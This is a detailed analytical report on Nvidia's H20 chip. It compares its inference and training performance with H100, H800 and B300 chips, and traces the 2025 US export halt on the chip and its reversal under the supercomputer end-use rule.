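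*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by LMSYS, the research organization behind SGLang, reports a comparable test of H100s running DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1. With prompts of the same length, each server of eight H100s read 50,300 tokens per second and wrote 17,400, both about three times the H20's figures.

This ratio is approximate. The H100 test used more servers, and its software was four months older. The output figure also depends on a simulation of speculative decoding, in which the team assumed that 70 percent of the guesses would be right. But DeepSeek's own service gives a similar result. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, the service averages 1,850 tokens per second on each H800 during decode, or 2.6 times Ant Group's best figure for the H20.

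The H100's lead is large but less than half of its 6.7-fold advantage in computing power, so specifications alone exaggerate how far the H20 falls behind in practice. In prefill, the H100s reached about a quarter of their theoretical speed, compared with half for the H20s. Because the H100 does the arithmetic in about a sixth of the time, delays in moving data between chips take up a larger share of the total time.

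### Speed for the money

According to Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance, an H20 costs 1.85 times as much as an L20, a cheaper Nvidia chip, and an H800 costs 5.28 times as much as an L20. For the same money, H20s provide 3.4 times the memory bandwidth of H800s but 43 percent of the computing power.

At these prices, Ant Group's H20s produce roughly 10 percent more tokens for the money in decode than DeepSeek's H800s. That difference is too small to mean much, given how different the two services are. The prices also reflect US policy, since the restrictions on the H800 probably made it scarcer and more expensive in China.

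ByteDance's system, MegaScale-Infer, divides the model itself between two kinds of chip to use the strengths of each. It computes attention on H20s and runs the experts on L40S chips, which have little memory but offer over four times as much computing power for the money as the H20. Zhu and colleagues tested it on three mixture-of-experts models with 132 to 317 billion parameters, using requests from ByteDance's own services. The typical request was short, with a 571-token prompt and a 159-token answer. MegaScale-Infer produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens per unit of cost as TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software, did on H20s alone.

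This supports the view that the H20 is strong in memory-heavy work and wasteful for other work, but the result depends on the kind of model. Zhu and colleagues assumed grouped-query attention, which suits the H20. With DeepSeek's compressed attention, the same division of work would put some of the heaviest arithmetic on the weakest processor. They also allowed 150 milliseconds per token, which is too slow for a chatbot, according to StepFun's paper.

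Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL-HEX*, compared the H20 and the H800 on much smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the cost of generating the trial answers used in reinforcement learning, which is ordinary inference. Each token cost about 2.7 times as much on the H800 as on the H20. They mistook ByteDance's relative prices for hourly rents in dollars, but this doesn't affect the comparison because it depends only on the ratio between the two prices.

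The H20's lower price accounts for the whole saving. The H800 costs 2.85 times as much in this calculation, so a 2.7-fold cost advantage means that each H20 generated about 5 percent fewer tokens per second than an H800. On small models, then, the H20 roughly matched a chip with the H100's computing power and memory bandwidth but did not beat it by 20 percent.

### Newer and larger models

The H20 has remained useful as models have grown. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how engineers, many of them from Ant Group, ran a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on H20s. They used the original 96-gigabyte version for prefill and the 141-gigabyte version for decode. Both versions had the same TPP.

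For a single user, eight of the 141-gigabyte H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second. The best reported figure for the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, was 384, or 1.42 times as many. In the number formats used, the B300 has about 46 times the computing power but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. The two results come from different teams, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they show that computing power matters little when the chips serve one user.

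In a version of the system spread over two servers, speculative decoding raised the speed for one user from 38 to 172 tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens. It uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and even the H20 has plenty of idle capacity when it serves one person.

Long prompts were still slow to process. Reading one million tokens took 43.7 seconds on four servers with a total of 32 H20s. A single server had enough memory for only one conversation of that length, so the engineers had to spread the model over more servers to handle several at once. LMSYS therefore recommends different arrangements for short prompts, long prompts, fast answers and large numbers of users.

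### When the H20 is better than an H100

In 2025, Somala cited the claimed 20 percent lead in his case for a ban, along with a 25 percent shorter wait between tokens. He added the essential condition "at low batch sizes". Bandwidth alone would shorten the wait by only 16 percent, so the 25 percent figure must include some other advantage or rest on a particular test.

An H20 writes answers faster than an H100 when the model uses grouped-query attention and few requests share the chips (fewer than about 44 for the dense 70-billion-parameter model). Its lead is then at most about 20 percent, unless the H100 lacks the memory for the model or its conversations, in which case the lead can be much larger. The H20 reads prompts more slowly than the H100 under almost any conditions, and it serves DeepSeek's models to large numbers of users at roughly a third of the H100's speed.

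Large commercial services benefit from filling their chips with requests, so for them the H20 is usually the slower chip. It can still be fast enough. Ant Group's fastest level of service delivers about 35 tokens per second to each user, and a company that needs more capacity can buy more H20s at a little over a third of the H800's price. Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100, so its higher speed mattered less to them than whether the H20 could run their models well enough at an acceptable cost. It evidently could for Ant Group, which described its H20 clusters as very large.

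## Whether H20s help to train models

Ant Group's H20s run a model that DeepSeek had already trained. How useful H20s are for training depends on the stage. For pre-training, they are a slow and expensive substitute for H100s. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pre-training, consists largely of inference, much of which H20s can do more cheaply than stronger chips.

### Pre-training

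At 16-bit precision, one H100 does as much arithmetic as 6.7 H20s. At the relative prices that Zhu and colleagues gave, 6.7 H20s cost about 2.3 times as much as one H800, which has the H100's computing power. A company that cannot buy H800s might still accept that price.

H20s have enough memory to train large models. During training, the chips must store the weights, the latest adjustment to each weight, and running averages of earlier adjustments. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) counts 16 bytes per weight for all of this. A model with 389 billion weights therefore needs about 6,200 gigabytes, the memory of 65 H20s or 78 H100s, plus some working space.

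Training on H20s is difficult because it takes so many of them. Replacing 1,000 H100s takes at least 6,700 H20s, and a cluster that large loses further efficiency. The chips must combine their results after every batch of text, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. If one chip in 10,000 fails each day, a cluster of 1,000 has a failure every ten days and a cluster of 6,700 has one every day and a half.

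Using more chips also shrinks each one's share of the work. A batch of four million tokens gives each chip 4,000 tokens when split among 1,000 H100s, but only about 600 when split among 6,700 H20s. Fixed delays, such as starting a calculation or waiting for a message, are then spread over fewer tokens. Developers can enlarge the batch, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from a larger batch than from a smaller one. The H20 still has as much time as the H100 to exchange results in the background, because its arithmetic is so slow that it takes as long to process 600 tokens as an H100 takes to process 4,000.

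Measurements by Yan and colleagues give an idea of the total loss. Their costs for updating the weights of small models imply that one H800 worked as fast as 8.9 H20s, compared with 6.7 in theory, so the H20s achieved about a quarter less of their theoretical speed than the H800 did. Their servers exchanged data at only 5 gigabytes per second, which is slow for a training cluster and may have increased the loss. They also report that five H20s could not match one H800 in training, but this is weaker evidence of a loss because they treat the two as equal in theory by listing the H800 at 756 teraflop/s. At the usual figure of 989, five H20s have only three quarters of an H800's computing power and should fall short even without any scaling loss.

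### The case of Hunyuan-Large

The main evidence that a Chinese company trained a large model on H20s concerns Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model that has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. IFP cites a copy of Tencent's software repository that mentions H20s in connection with training the model, and an independent analysis that concluded Tencent trained it on H20s.

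IFP acknowledges that the published instructions cover only fine-tuning, which means training a pre-trained model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computation that pre-training does. The instructions are good evidence that Tencent considered H20s adequate for fine-tuning, but they do not show which chips Tencent used for pre-training. It could have used H800s or older chips that Chinese companies had bought before the rules changed.

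IFP also calculated how long pre-training would have taken on about 2,700 H20s, roughly the largest number that a US rule on supercomputers allowed in one cluster. The model reportedly required 3.5 × 10^24 operations. No cluster reaches its theoretical speed, and engineers call the fraction that it does reach its utilization. At 40 percent, the calculation is:

- Theoretical speed: 2,700 × 148 trillion = 4.0 × 10^17 operations per second
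- Actual speed: 40 percent of that, or 1.6 × 10^17 operations per second
- Time: 3.5 × 10^24 ÷ 1.6 × 10^17 = 2.2 × 10^7 seconds, or a little over eight months

IFP gives a range of four to nine months, but the lower end requires 90 percent utilization, which is unrealistic for a cluster of this size. IFP thinks the true minimum is much closer to nine months.

By the same calculation, 2,048 H800s would need about 50 days. This agrees with DeepSeek's statement that it trained DeepSeek-V3, a model of roughly comparable scale, in less than two months on that many H800s. IFP concludes that Tencent probably would not have waited eight months and so must have had a larger cluster of H20s. The conclusion is reasonable if Tencent did pre-train the model on H20s, but the fine-tuning instructions are weak evidence that it did.

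Whatever Tencent did, pre-training Hunyuan-Large on H20s in 50 days would take about 13,700 chips, before any additional losses in the larger cluster. At IFP's average price of $12,000 each, they would cost about $164 million, which a company of Tencent's size could afford. A model requiring ten times as much arithmetic would need about 137,000 H20s working closely together for the same 50 days. Pre-training on H20s is therefore possible, but it becomes harder as models grow.

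### How reinforcement learning works

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text that mostly already exists. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns from its own attempts at a task. A round of RL on mathematics problems has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem in a batch. Each solution is a rollout.
2. A program checks the answers and scores each rollout, for example with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a program cannot check the answer, another model may do the scoring.
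3. The training program adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely.
4. The chips that write the rollouts load the new weights, and the next round begins.

GRPO, a widely used method, compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score from the rollout's own score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout then gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these values.

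If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some developers therefore keep generating rollouts until they have enough problems with mixed results. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which this took up to 5.7 times the planned number of rollouts in a round.

Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning is ordinary inference, so the H20's high memory bandwidth helps as it does when serving customers. Updating the weights resembles pre-training, because the rollouts are already complete and the chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

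Yang and colleagues measured this difference on H100s, whose matrix arithmetic units were active 10 percent of the time while the model wrote rollouts and 56 percent during weight updates. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's computing power, so in this case it could have handled the average load of the rollouts, though perhaps not the peak load. The load falls toward the end of each round, when most rollouts have finished and each chip is working on only a few long ones.

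Developers can run both steps on the same chips in turn, or divide the chips into two groups that work at the same time. With two groups, they can use a different type of chip for each. To keep both groups busy, they usually let the updates use rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that such outdated rollouts reduce accuracy, but a delay of one round seems to do little harm. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's scores improved almost identically with and without that delay.

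### How much of RL is inference

The more of the training time rollouts take, the more work a developer can move to H20s. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of training time spent on rollouts for a model that learned to repair software. The table compares this result with others, all from systems in which the same chips alternated between generating rollouts and updating the weights.

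| Study | Model and task | Chips | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, *ROSE* | 8 and 32 billion parameters, a game and household tasks | H800 | over 70% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 billion, mathematics with short solutions | A800 | 71% |
| Yang and colleagues | 14 billion, mathematics with long reasoning | H100 | 55% |
| Gao and colleagues, *RollArt* | 8 billion, software repair | H800 | 54% |
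| Yang and colleagues | 8 billion, very short programs | RTX 4090 | 32% |

The figures are not fully comparable. The *ROSE* figure covers the whole rollout stage, including time spent waiting for the game or simulated household to respond, while the others cover only the time spent generating text. In the software-repair test, setting up the environments in which the model ran its code took another 15 percent of the time. When a setup failed, the average round grew from 366 to 513 seconds, a delay that no AI chip could have prevented.

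Still, rollouts take about half the time or more unless the answers are very short. In the test of long reasoning on H100s, weight updates and the preparation for them took 44 percent of each round. If other chips had generated the rollouts, the same H100s could have done about 2.3 times as many updates. This is the main reason for a company with few H100s or H800s to use H20s in training.

### Mixing H20s with H800s

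In *AREAL-HEX* (November 2025), Yan and colleagues tested how much mixing H800s and H20s helps. They used GRPO to train three published models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. They compared three sets of chips with nearly the same total price: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. In the mixed set, a scheduling program assigned each chip either to generate rollouts or to update weights.

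The mixed set trained the models 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the sets with only one kind of chip. In further tests, also at equal budgets, mixed chips were 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone. The reason is that each chip is cheaper for a different part of the work. On average, H20s were 2.72 times as cost-efficient as H800s at writing rollouts, and H800s were 3.12 times as cost-efficient at updating weights. The costs for the 7-billion-parameter model show what an ideal mixture could save. They are in relative units, so only the proportions matter:

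| Cost per token | H800s only | H20s only | H20s write, H800s update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rollouts | 11.40 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| Updating weights | 3.05 | 9.51 | 3.05 |
| Total | 14.45 | 13.66 | 7.20 |

If the model trains once on every token it generates, the ideal mixture of chips costs about half as much as either chip alone. The gain for this model was smaller in the further tests, where the mixed chips ran 1.31 times as fast as H800s for the same money, making them about a quarter cheaper per token.

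Part of the gap comes from moving new weights between the two kinds of chip. These transfers took on average 13.5 percent of the training time in mixed sets, compared with 1.9 percent when all the chips were H800s. The ratio of the two chips also matters. By the figures in the table, one H800 updating weights can keep up with nearly four H20s writing rollouts. The set with 24 of each had only one H20 per H800, so about 14 of its H800s would have had to write rollouts too. At best, it could therefore train about 1.5 times as fast as 32 H800s.

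The costs in the table also suggest that H20s should train this model about as fast as H800s of the same total price, but in the further tests the H20s reached less than half the H800s' speed. To balance the work, about 61 of 88 H20s would have to update weights, compared with about seven of 32 H800s. Yan and colleagues report that training on large numbers of H20s scaled poorly. RL on H20s alone therefore works, but wastes much of their advantage in writing rollouts.

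In another comparison, more relevant to export controls, they matched the speed of 24 H800s with a mixed set of 32 chips that cost 32 percent less. Given the prices they used, that set must have been eight H800s and 24 H20s. The H20s therefore replaced 16 H800s, and the developer needed only a third as many of the restricted chips.

The models tested were small, however, and today's leading ones have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Mathematics problems also suit the H20, because the prompts are short and the solutions long. The cost comparison depends on Zhu and colleagues' relative prices, but the case for mixing the chips holds even if the price ratio changes a lot. In these tests, the H20 is cheaper for rollouts as long as an H800 costs at least 5 percent more than an H20, and the H800 is cheaper for updates unless it costs about nine times as much.

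Companies can also avoid wasting strong chips on rollouts without using H20s. Yang and colleagues ran rollouts and weight updates on the same chips at the same time, so that the updates used arithmetic capacity the rollouts left idle. On H100s, this raised matrix unit activity from 10 to 51 percent. Across three types of chip, the system trained 1.11 to 2.24 times as fast as the better of two existing systems. A company with plenty of H100s may therefore gain little from adding H20s, but one that is short of strong chips can use this method and still benefit from additional chips for rollouts.

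Other accelerators can also generate rollouts. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) divided rollouts among H800s and two chips from other makers, the BI-V150 and the A910X. At the hourly prices the paper lists, those two chips offer about twice as much memory bandwidth for the money as the H800. Each has less than half the H20's bandwidth, so replacing one H20 would take several.

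### Rollouts in another datacenter

Pre-training is hard to spread over several datacenters because all the chips must repeatedly exchange large amounts of data. Rollouts are much easier to move to a separate datacenter. Each one is independent of the others, and the chips generating them only send finished texts, which are small, to the chips training the model and receive new weights once per round.

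Zhong and colleagues, at Peking University and StepFun, tested H20s in the reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter model. They generated the rollouts (the model's sample outputs) on 32 H20s in a cloud datacenter and updated the weights on H800s elsewhere, over a dedicated 80-gigabit-per-second link. For the same money, this arrangement trained the model 1.23 to 1.31 times as fast as H800s in a single datacenter. Sending the new weights took less than 2 percent of each training round, even for a 72-billion-parameter model.

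The result agrees with that of Yan and colleagues, but the two are not entirely independent, since both rest on the assumption that an H800 costs 2.85 times as much as an H20. Zhong and colleagues also used mathematics and programming problems with solutions of up to 20,000 tokens, which again suits the H20. Their test also shows that a company can keep a small number of the stronger H800s in one place and rent H20s wherever they are available, without installing the two side by side.

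*ROSE* generates rollouts on chips that are already serving customers. AI services install enough chips for their busiest moments, so much of the capacity is idle the rest of the time. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s and found that the chips used an average of 18.9 percent of their computing capacity and 14.3 percent of their memory. Their system loads a second model onto the serving chips to generate rollouts in the idle time, and gives customers' requests priority when they increase.

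With 16 to 64 serving chips available in this way, RL ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of training chips, and the service still met its targets for response time. Part of the gain comes from the extra hardware, though the company had already paid for it. The system also reduces traffic between datacenters by sending only the weights that changed, which are less than 5 percent of the total in a typical round. Sending them takes less than 20 seconds even over a 20-gigabit-per-second link.

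The experiments used H800s. The method would probably help less on H20s because these tasks require the model to read a lot of text, but it does not depend on a particular chip. A company that buys H20s to run a chatbot could use them for RL at night without moving them. Whether they serve as inference or training chips would then depend on what software the company runs at a given hour.

### Tasks with many turns

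Developers increasingly use RL to train agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. An agent that repairs software might open a file, change a line, run a test and read the error message. Each step adds text that the model has to read before it can continue. *ROSE* reports measurements of two workloads in which the model read 77 and 86 percent of all tokens and wrote the rest. The H20 is weak at prefill, the stage in which a model reads tokens.

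In *RollArt*, Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same, on two tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. On math tasks with fewer than five turns, the H20s completed the rollouts in 49 to 79 percent of the time the H800s took. In FrozenLake, a game in which the model crosses a grid in 20 to 100 turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time.

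They then trained models on a mixture of tasks and compared three sets of chips for the rollouts, again at about equal cost: 72 H800s, 208 H20s, and 64 H800s with 24 H20s. Another 32 H800s updated the weights in every case. The mixed set was 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800s alone and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as the H20s alone. The H20s alone were slowest because so many of the tasks required frequent reading. H20s made up only about 12 percent of the mixed set's cost and played a much smaller role than in the tests with mathematics alone.

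A developer can also split each rollout between chips, with H800s processing the input and H20s generating the output. On software-repair tasks, this reduced rollout time by only 3 to 5 percent for a dense model with 32 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, rollouts ran 11 to 21 percent faster.

Alibaba has used RollArt to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its programming product, Qoder. The run used more than 3,000 chips. Five of every six generated rollouts, and the rest updated weights. The average number of turns ranged from one to 48, depending on the task, so H20s would have suited some tasks much better than others.

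### Synthetic data

Inference also contributes to training through synthetic data, which is text generated by one model and used to train another. A developer might have a strong model solve a million problems, discard the solutions with wrong answers, and train a smaller model on the rest. DeepSeek made the models used in *AREAL-HEX* by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on text generated by its own larger model, R1.

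Generating synthetic data is even easier to separate from the rest of training than generating rollouts. The chips that generate it don't need a connection to the training cluster or new weights after every round. A company can produce the text months in advance and use it for several models.

In Ant Group's tests, each H20 running DeepSeek-R1 generated up to 714 tokens per second in decode. At that rate, 800 H20s would generate a trillion tokens in about 20 days, not counting the chips needed to process the prompts. Training a model of R1's design on that text would take about six operations per token for each of the 37 billion weights it uses, or 2.2 × 10^23 operations for a trillion tokens. At 40 percent utilization, this would take the same 800 H20s 54 days, and 800 H100s about eight.

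The main difficulty with synthetic data is quality, not volume. The text is only as good as the model that writes it, unless the developer can reliably pick out the best parts. In mathematics and programming, developers can do this by checking answers with a program or running the code. Essays and medical judgments are much harder to check, and errors in the synthetic text can pass into the new model.

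### What H20s cannot replace

A developer that wants to use H20s efficiently in RL still needs stronger chips for the weight updates. In Alibaba's run with more than 3,000 chips, about 500 would have updated weights. If those were H800s, replacing them at the rate of 8.9 H20s per H800 would take about 4,450 H20s, more than the whole cluster. The rate comes from tests of small models, so the number for a large one could be higher or lower. Still, a modest stock of H800s makes a large stock of H20s much more useful for training, so smuggled or previously purchased chips matter even to a company with plenty of H20s.

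H20s also can't replace strong chips for pre-training the largest models, and RL needs a pre-trained model to start from. But a company can download one, and the RL experiments described here all started from published Qwen models or versions of them. A company with some H800s and many H20s can therefore considerably improve the reasoning of a good open model, even if it lacks the computing power to create such a model.

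How much RL can achieve still depends on the model it starts with. If a model never solves a certain kind of problem, all of its rollouts on those problems receive the same score, and under GRPO it learns nothing from them, however many the H20s generate. The developer then has to find easier problems, obtain worked solutions from a stronger model, or pre-train a better model, and pre-training again requires chips with more computing power.

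## How Washington stopped and then permitted H20 sales

The United States stopped H20 exports in April 2025 by notifying Nvidia that it needed a license, and three months later it assured the company that it would grant one. BIS published no new rule for either decision. Most of what is known about them comes from Nvidia's financial filings and officials' remarks to reporters.

### The orders of early 2025

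Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, said at his Senate confirmation hearing on January 29, 2025, that the United States must stop China from "using our tools to compete with us". Chinese demand for the H20 was growing quickly because companies wanted to run DeepSeek's new models. According to IFP, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s by early April. At an average price of $12,000, that is about 1.33 million chips, more than the roughly one million already in China.

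IFP cites press reports that officials were discussing tighter limits, and then an April 9 NPR report that the administration had backed off after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. The same day, the government told Nvidia it now needed a license to export the H20 to China. It is unclear whether NPR's information was out of date or the administration changed its mind again.

Nvidia made the notice public on April 15. The same day, IFP published *The H20 Problem*, which called for such a notice. The paper therefore can't have prompted the decision, but it sets out in detail the legal argument the government relied on.

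### The supercomputer rule

The H20 fell below the 2023 limits on chips, but US regulations also restrict how buyers may use weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that a chip will help to build, run or maintain a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

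The regulations define a supercomputer by two properties:

- **Speed:** at least 200 petaflop/s in single precision (32-bit numbers) or 100 petaflop/s in double precision (64-bit numbers).
- **Size:** a volume of 41,600 cubic feet or less, which may include the empty floor between racks. BIS gives the example of 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high.

The rule covers any chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations per second or exchanges at least 150 gigabytes per second with other chips. The H20 far exceeds both figures.

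IFP argued that the $16 billion of orders would probably lead to breaches of this rule. The rule covered the chips, and they were going to China, so a breach depended only on whether the buyers put enough of them in one place. IFP calculated that 2,703 H20s reach 200 petaflop/s. The three companies would have had to divide their 1.33 million chips among at least 494 clusters to keep every cluster below that number. IFP considered this very unlikely because large clusters are more efficient and companies seldom choose to build many small ones.

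An exporter breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but the regulations count being aware that such use is highly probable as knowledge. They also require exporters to investigate warning signs. IFP regarded the size of the orders as a warning sign. In its view, Nvidia therefore had to find a satisfactory explanation, give up the sale, or consult BIS and wait for an answer.

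### How many H20s make a supercomputer

IFP's figure of about 2,700 chips depends on which of the H20's speeds goes into the calculation. Its paper lists two speeds for 32-bit numbers: 74 teraflop/s in a format called TF32, and 44 teraflop/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. TF32 accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying them, which makes it faster and is accurate enough for most AI work. IFP used the TF32 speed. Since 200 petaflop/s is 200,000 teraflop/s, the two calculations are:

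- TF32: 200,000 ÷ 74 = 2,702.7, or 2,703 chips
- Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic: 200,000 ÷ 44 = 4,545.5, or 4,546 chips

The definition refers to single precision, the usual name for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so 4,546 is the more natural reading. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) evidently read it that way, since it put the threshold at roughly 4,550 H20s in a letter to Lutnick that cites IFP's paper.

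| | TF32 | Ordinary 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| H20s that reach 200 petaflop/s | 2,703 | 4,546 |
| Clusters needed to keep 1.33 million chips below the threshold | 494 | 294 |
| Space for one cluster at the threshold, in IFP's layout | about 15,300 cubic feet | about 25,600 cubic feet |

IFP's argument from the size of the orders still holds after the correction, since 294 small clusters are hardly more plausible than 494. The correction weakens IFP's claim that Tencent had already broken the rule by training Hunyuan-Large, because a cluster below the higher threshold could have trained the model in about five months instead of eight. A footnote in IFP's paper gives training times of 67 to 151 days, which are correct for about 4,550 chips but not for 2,700.

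Under the size limit, whether a datacenter counts as a supercomputer can also depend on how densely its servers are packed. IFP's layout puts four servers in each rack, and at that density 4,546 H20s fit easily into 41,600 cubic feet. With two servers in each rack, they would take up about 51,000 cubic feet. No 41,600-cubic-foot section of the building would then reach 200 petaflop/s by the ordinary 32-bit measure, so even a very large datacenter could fall outside the definition. By IFP's TF32 measure, it would still count as a supercomputer. IFP notes that the definition leaves open how much floor space to include and whether cooling equipment counts.

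It is also unclear how the rule applies to chips that only do inference. The rule defines a supercomputer as a computing "system", and BIS adds in a note that one typically has thousands of closely coupled cores. Chips that train one model together clearly fit this definition. Chips that serve a chatbot usually work in much smaller groups, such as the 16 H20s that Ant Group used for decode in its test. If 5,000 H20s in one hall are split into about 300 separate groups to serve customers, their owner could argue that they are not one system. IFP assumed that the buyers would connect their chips into large clusters, which is more likely if they intended to train models.

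### The letter of April 9

Section 744.23 also allows BIS to tell an individual company, through an "is informed" letter, that certain exports need a license because there is an "unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use. BIS therefore did not have to show that Nvidia knew of any planned supercomputer. The deputy assistant secretary for export administration must give the notice or direct someone else to do so, and BIS must follow an oral notice with a written one within two working days.

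According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a disclosure to investors, the notice covered the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia needed a license to send such chips to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or to the other countries under a US arms embargo. It also needed one to supply companies headquartered in those places or with an ultimate parent there, so a sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore would require a license. On April 14, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

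The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. In a note added to its paper, IFP wrote that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. In its own disclosure, Nvidia mentioned the risk but no finding that anyone had broken the rule.

The stated reason does not explain why the letter singled out bandwidth. Whether a group of chips counts as a supercomputer depends on its computing power and physical volume, not its memory bandwidth. Yet the letter identified chips by the speed of their memory and links, which the 2023 limits had left out. It also covered every sale, however small. A hospital buying one server with eight H20s would have needed a license, although such a server reaches only about 0.35 petaflop/s.

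Controlling every sale makes practical sense because BIS can hardly check how many chips stand in one hall once they are in China. That difficulty does less to explain the bandwidth test. The letter would not have covered a new Nvidia chip with the H20's computing power but slower memory and links, even though buyers could have built a supercomputer, as the rule defines it, from the same number of them. The wording therefore suggests that officials were at least partly concerned about the H20's strength in inference and used the supercomputer rule because it was already available.

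The wording is also ambiguous. Read literally, the letter would cover any chip with either fast memory or fast links. But "combination thereof" could also mean the sum of the two, which is 4.9 terabytes per second for the H20. In that case, the letter might still cover a chip with faster memory and slower links.

The letter required a license and did not formally ban sales, but an application was unlikely to succeed. Section 744.23 sets a presumption of denial for most exports to China, except for datacenter chips in category 3A090.b, which get case-by-case review. The H20 was slightly too weak for that category, so it faced a stricter rule than a slightly stronger chip would have. Another exception applies if an unrestricted foreign product performs the same function, which gave Nvidia a reason to emphasize the quality of its Chinese competitors' chips.

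### What the halt cost Nvidia

Nvidia could not easily sell its stock of H20s outside China. When it disclosed the letter, it expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. Six weeks later, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion. The following table shows those results and the next quarter's, which Nvidia published in August.

| | Quarter to April 27, 2025 | Quarter to July 27, 2025 |
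|---|---|---|
| H20 sales | $4.6 billion, before the letter | about $0.65 billion, to one customer outside China |
| H20 sales lost | $2.5 billion | about $8.0 billion (forecast in May) |
| Effect of H20 stock and commitments on costs | $4.5 billion charge | $0.18 billion of the charge reversed |

The lost sales total about $10.5 billion over the two quarters. A Reuters story in The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that Nvidia had forecast $15 billion in lost revenue. The figures in the table reach that total only with the $4.5 billion charge, which is a cost rather than lost revenue. The forecast may have included the charge or covered a longer period.

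The filings also allow a rough check of the reported $16 billion in orders behind IFP's argument. The H20s that Nvidia sold before the letter, could not ship afterward, or had expected to sell in the next quarter were worth about $15.1 billion in total, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same orders.

IFP had argued that stopping the orders would benefit American buyers, because Nvidia could use the manufacturing capacity for better chips. That is plausible for future production, since demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply. It does not apply to the H20s already made, and the size of the charge suggests there were many.

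The halt was expensive but did not threaten Nvidia. The company's total revenue rose 6 percent to $46.7 billion in the quarter after the letter, even though it sold no H20s to customers in China.

### The reversal in July

On July 14, Nvidia announced that it was applying for licenses to resume H20 sales and that the government had assured the company it would grant them soon. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had met President Trump a few days earlier. The license requirement remained in force, but the government was now willing to approve applications.

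Lutnick explained the decision the next day, telling Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). He was referring to an agreement under which China would resume exports of rare earths, which it had stopped in retaliation for Trump's tariffs. Manufacturers need these metals for strong magnets, among other things. On CNBC, Lutnick said the United States had told the Chinese in the trade negotiations that it would start selling the chips again. NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) connects his remark with talks held in Geneva and London after American tariffs had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs 125 percent.

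Lutnick also gives a different reason in Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*, where he calls the H20 only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and says the United States wants Chinese companies to keep using American technology. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to that technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly argued in August that the sales would help prevent Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, from setting the standard in other countries.

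These explanations conflict to some extent. If the United States benefits from Chinese dependence on its chips, it had a reason to resume sales without getting anything in return, but officials presumably saw some disadvantage in the sales if they were a concession in exchange for rare earths. Both can be partly true, since a government may well demand something in return for what it was inclined to do anyway.

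Accounts also differ on how much the rare earths mattered. Lutnick presented the H20 as part of the agreement, while Fortune wrote more cautiously that Chinese pressure "likely played a role". The timing fits Lutnick's account, but it would also fit if Huang had persuaded the president at their meeting. Lutnick gave Reuters no details. His statements are good evidence that American negotiators offered the H20 in the talks, but they do not show that China would have withheld rare earths without it.

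None of these reasons concerned the risk that the government had named in April. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, had supported the halt. In a letter to Lutnick on July 18, he raised the risk again, asked why the policy had changed, and reminded Lutnick of his testimony at his confirmation hearing. He wrote that there was growing evidence of Chinese companies building supercomputers with H20s, but he took his main example, Tencent, from IFP's paper, so it adds no independent evidence.

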